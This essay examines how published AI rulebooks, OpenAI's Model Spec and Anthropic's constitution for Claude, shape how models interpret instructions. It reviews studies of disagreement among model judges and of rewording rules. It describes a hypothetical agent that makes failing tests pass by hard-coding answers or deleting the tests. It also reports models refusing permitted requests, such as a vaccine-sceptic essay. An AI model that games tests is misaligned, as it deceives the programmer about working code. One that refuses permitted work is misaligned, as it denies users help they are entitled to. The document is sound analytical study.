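Suppose a programmer has written software that calculates delivery dates. Some of its automatic tests fail because the software ignores leap years, and she tells an agent, "Make the failing tests pass." The agent could correct the calculation, add code that recognises the dates used in the tests and returns the expected answers, or delete the tests.

Both documents favour correcting the calculation. For Claude, the underlying goal is presumably working software. Askell and colleagues say that an obstacle such as a failed test might lead Claude to talk itself into cheating, and they would much rather it reported that it couldn't do the task as specified. OpenAI's rules lead to the same result because they require the model to follow the spirit of the request and stay within the agreed scope, and the programmer hasn't agreed to lose her tests.

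The rules settle less if one of the tests is wrong. Suppose it expects a delivery on 29 February 2027, a date that doesn't exist. A correct program can't pass this test, so the agent has to change the test, make the program incorrect or go back to the programmer. If the agent's developer has forbidden changes to tests, OpenAI's ranking excludes the first option, but it doesn't show what the programmer would want instead. Both documents give the agent good reason to tell her about the problem. If she had said, "Just hard-code the answers, it's for a demo," the agent would have a different goal, and neither set of rules described here obviously prevents an agent from pursuing it.

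### What a published rule adds

In training, a language model acquires something like the prior of the listener in the Rational Speech Act model, and users can't inspect it. A published rule fixes part of that prior in the open. If *r* stands for the rules, the interpretation function becomes

*i*(instruction, context, *r*) = goal,

where *r* is the same for every user and anyone can read it.

Written rules reduce the user's uncertainty about the system, even when they don't make the system more certain about the user. Suppose a programmer thinks there is a 70% chance that an unfamiliar agent will repair her code and a 30% chance that it will rig the result. Her uncertainty is *H*(0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits. If she reads a rule against rigging and believes the agent follows it 95% of the time, her uncertainty falls to *H*(0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits.

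A known rule also gives meaning to what a user leaves out of an instruction. If she knows that the agent repairs code unless told otherwise, her silence is some evidence that she wants a repair. Without a shared rule, she might just not have thought about it.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Spec explains what it takes to override each kind of default. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly overridden the guideline against swearing. Other defaults can be overridden only by an explicit instruction. A model that follows one of these will ignore hints about what the user wants until she states it, so it does poorly on the evidence test for goal replacement. Publishing the default makes this less serious, because a user who has read it knows she has to ask explicitly.

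Most users probably haven't read OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI said on its podcast that it writes the Spec primarily for human readers and never changes the wording merely to teach its models better. Anthropic's constitution is partly addressed to Claude. Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if Anthropic thinks the constitution is inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version better suited to them.

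Published rules can also mislead. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 edition that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. The October 2026 revision removed most of the detailed style guidance, so users can no longer look up those defaults, whether or not the models still follow them.

### Interpreting the rules of interpretation

Rules for interpreting English instructions are also written in English. "Neither too literally nor too liberally" doesn't specify how literal is too literal, and two careful readers could disagree about whether deleting an obsolete test fits the spirit of the programmer's request. A further rule could settle that disagreement, but someone would have to interpret that rule too.

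Both companies have written further rules. OpenAI intends the opening part of the Spec to help resolve ambiguities in the rest. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the constitution "the most coherent version of itself", based on the text, the reasons given in it and Claude's understanding of Anthropic's intentions. This is close to Dworkin's view of how judges should read the law. But readers can also disagree about which version is the most coherent.

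Wittgenstein said that people must at some point follow a rule without using another rule to interpret it. A language model has to get that ability from training. The text of a rule therefore can't guarantee how a model will apply it, so it is useful to ask how much different readers of the same text agree.

### How far models and judges diverge

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests on which the rules give unclear guidance. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three language models then wrote requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict, as well as versions in which the user clearly favours one side. In one of these versions, a user asks for a paragraph, without caveats, that promises the board a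 50% saving from moving to the cloud.

This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, of which the researchers considered about 300,000 sufficiently distinct. They gave the scenarios to 12 models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described possible answers on a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers placed each model's answer on that scale. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using the larger of the figures for the two values. They counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart.

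At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often models diverge in ordinary use. Models from different companies also follow different rules, so one would expect some disagreement even if every model followed its own rules perfectly.

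The five OpenAI models give a better test because OpenAI trained all of them to follow its Spec. Three models from different companies (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole Spec and judged whether each answer complied. An answer failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | All five models passed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
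| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five very different answers all fail, the Spec may have ruled out every option. Zhang and colleagues found contradictions in the Spec that can do this, for example between assuming that a user has good intentions and withholding information that could be dangerous. But even in the last row, at least one answer passed in about 95% of scenarios, so the models usually had an acceptable option.

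OpenAI's Model Spec sometimes left a lot of room for interpretation. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed all the responses. Zhang and colleagues think this shows that the Spec is not detailed enough. OpenAI could also have left the choice to the models deliberately, but the user would probably care which answer she got.

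The verdicts depended heavily on the judge. Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1%, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Two judges agreed on an answer about 72% of the time on average, which is less impressive than it sounds. Since they flagged about 40% of answers overall, two judges who flagged answers at random at that rate would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

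κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement when judges decided by majority vote, and in 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer.

Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' reasoning and attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations, not carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and one of the OpenAI models wrote it. The judge o3 passed the curriculum because it found no false statements, while Claude judged that leaving out established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. In another, the model refused a user's request to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis. Gemini approved the refusal under the section on the letter and spirit of instructions, which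 is meant to settle how to read requests and lets a model push back against those that harm the user's own interests. Claude objected because the Spec allows users to have their own material transformed.

In the Holocaust case, everyone understood what the user wanted, but the judges disagreed about whether the model should do it. That is not a problem of interpretation in the narrow sense. The wording of rules also matters. *SpecEval* (2025), which audited 16 models using 2,360 prompts, found statements in developers' specifications whose exact wording may not express what the developer intended.

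### Canons and clearer rules

Courts have long used canons of construction, which are general rules for reading statutes. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether canons would make language models agree more. Agreement matters for training as well as evaluation. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a model judges which of two answers better follows a written principle. Those judgments help train the next model, so if the principle is read inconsistently, the training is inconsistent too.

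Researchers adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and asked five open models whether answers in real conversations complied with each one. They measured disagreement in each case by the entropy of the models' verdicts. With two possible verdicts, a unanimous vote scores 0, a four-to-one split about 0.72 and a three-to-two split about 0.97. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in more than 85%.

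The researchers gave the judges twelve approaches to interpreting the five rules that had divided the panel most. One kept narrowly to the text, one looked broadly to the purpose, and ten came from more specific canons. Disagreement was highest, or nearly so, when the judges had no such guidance. Many canons reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

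Restricting the permitted ways of reading a rule can increase the entropy of the verdicts, although He et al. argue that it can't, because fewer ways are left. If nine ways of reading give "compliant" and one gives "non-compliant", the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If a restriction leaves one of each, the entropy rises to 1 bit. A canon helps only if the readings it permits tend to agree.

Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. The researchers used a small language model to revise five rules and tested the revisions on 5,000 new conversations.

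| Rule, in brief | Original | Revised | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and slavery | Discourage and oppose | Not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy and property | Respect | Not infringe | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and speech | Respect | Not contain content that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimise | Prioritise actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
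| Long-term risks | Minimise | Prioritise actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of seven human reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning in these revisions, but the first one looks like a real change. A recipe for soup doesn't promote torture, so it clearly satisfies the revised rule. Whether it "opposes" torture is debatable, and that probably explains much of the original disagreement. The new rule is easier to apply because it demands less. (The paper's discussion describes the two versions the wrong way round, but its list of rules is clear.)

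The near-zero figures also come from a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which played 12 interpreters by following 12 different prompts. They show that the model reached the same verdict however the researchers told it to read the rule, but not that people or other models would agree. A bad rule can also produce agreement, since everyone would apply "every answer complies" in the same way. He and colleagues limited how far a revision could depart from the original wording, and they accept that a rule can be read consistently without being read as its author intended.

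### Precedent and correction

Written rules can reduce the indeterminacy of instructions, but no set of rules can remove it completely, because the rules also need interpreting. Users who wondered how a model would interpret "make the failing tests pass" may now wonder how it will interpret "letter and spirit". Still, a rule against rigging test results settles the ordinary cases, even if it leaves some doubtful ones, and the experiments with canons suggest that even general advice about reading can reduce disagreement.

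Courts reduce it further by means other than wording. He and colleagues note that judges follow earlier decisions, higher courts review lower ones, and legislatures and agencies rewrite laws that cause problems. They find that the methods for training models on written principles lack comparable safeguards.

The examples in the Model Spec work a little like precedents. In one, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. All the OpenAI models in the stress test refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the tobacco example shows that the models should have written it. A lawyer might answer that the cases differ, because a business plan needn't contain false claims about health. An example settles only the cases that closely resemble it, so readers can still disagree about the rest. A second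 example, about an essay defending a false claim, would settle this disagreement.

A company can amend its rules more easily than a legislature can. OpenAI's release notes list five revisions of the Spec between September 2025 and October 2026. thezvi argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is much too early to make Anthropic's document hard to amend, which seems right while developers are still discovering its faults. But frequent amendments give users less time to learn how a model applies a rule before the rule changes.

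The comparison with courts therefore suggests that written rules reduce indeterminacy when the rule-writers also collect disputed cases, decide them and publish the decisions. Neither study tested this directly. An experiment could give one group of judges the rules alone and another the rules with a hundred decided cases, then compare how well each group predicts the rule-writers' decisions on new cases. Measuring whether judges agree with the rule-writers, as well as with each other, would show whether they had learned the intended meaning from the decided cases or just a shared habit.

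Users have a smaller part in this process than the parties to a lawsuit do. Someone who loses in court may be able to appeal, and the result can bind later courts. When the programmer tells an agent that she never wanted her tests deleted, her correction may affect only that conversation. If the agent remembers the correction, it can apply it to her later requests, but other programmers who make the same request will benefit only if the developer hears about the mistake and changes the rules or the training.
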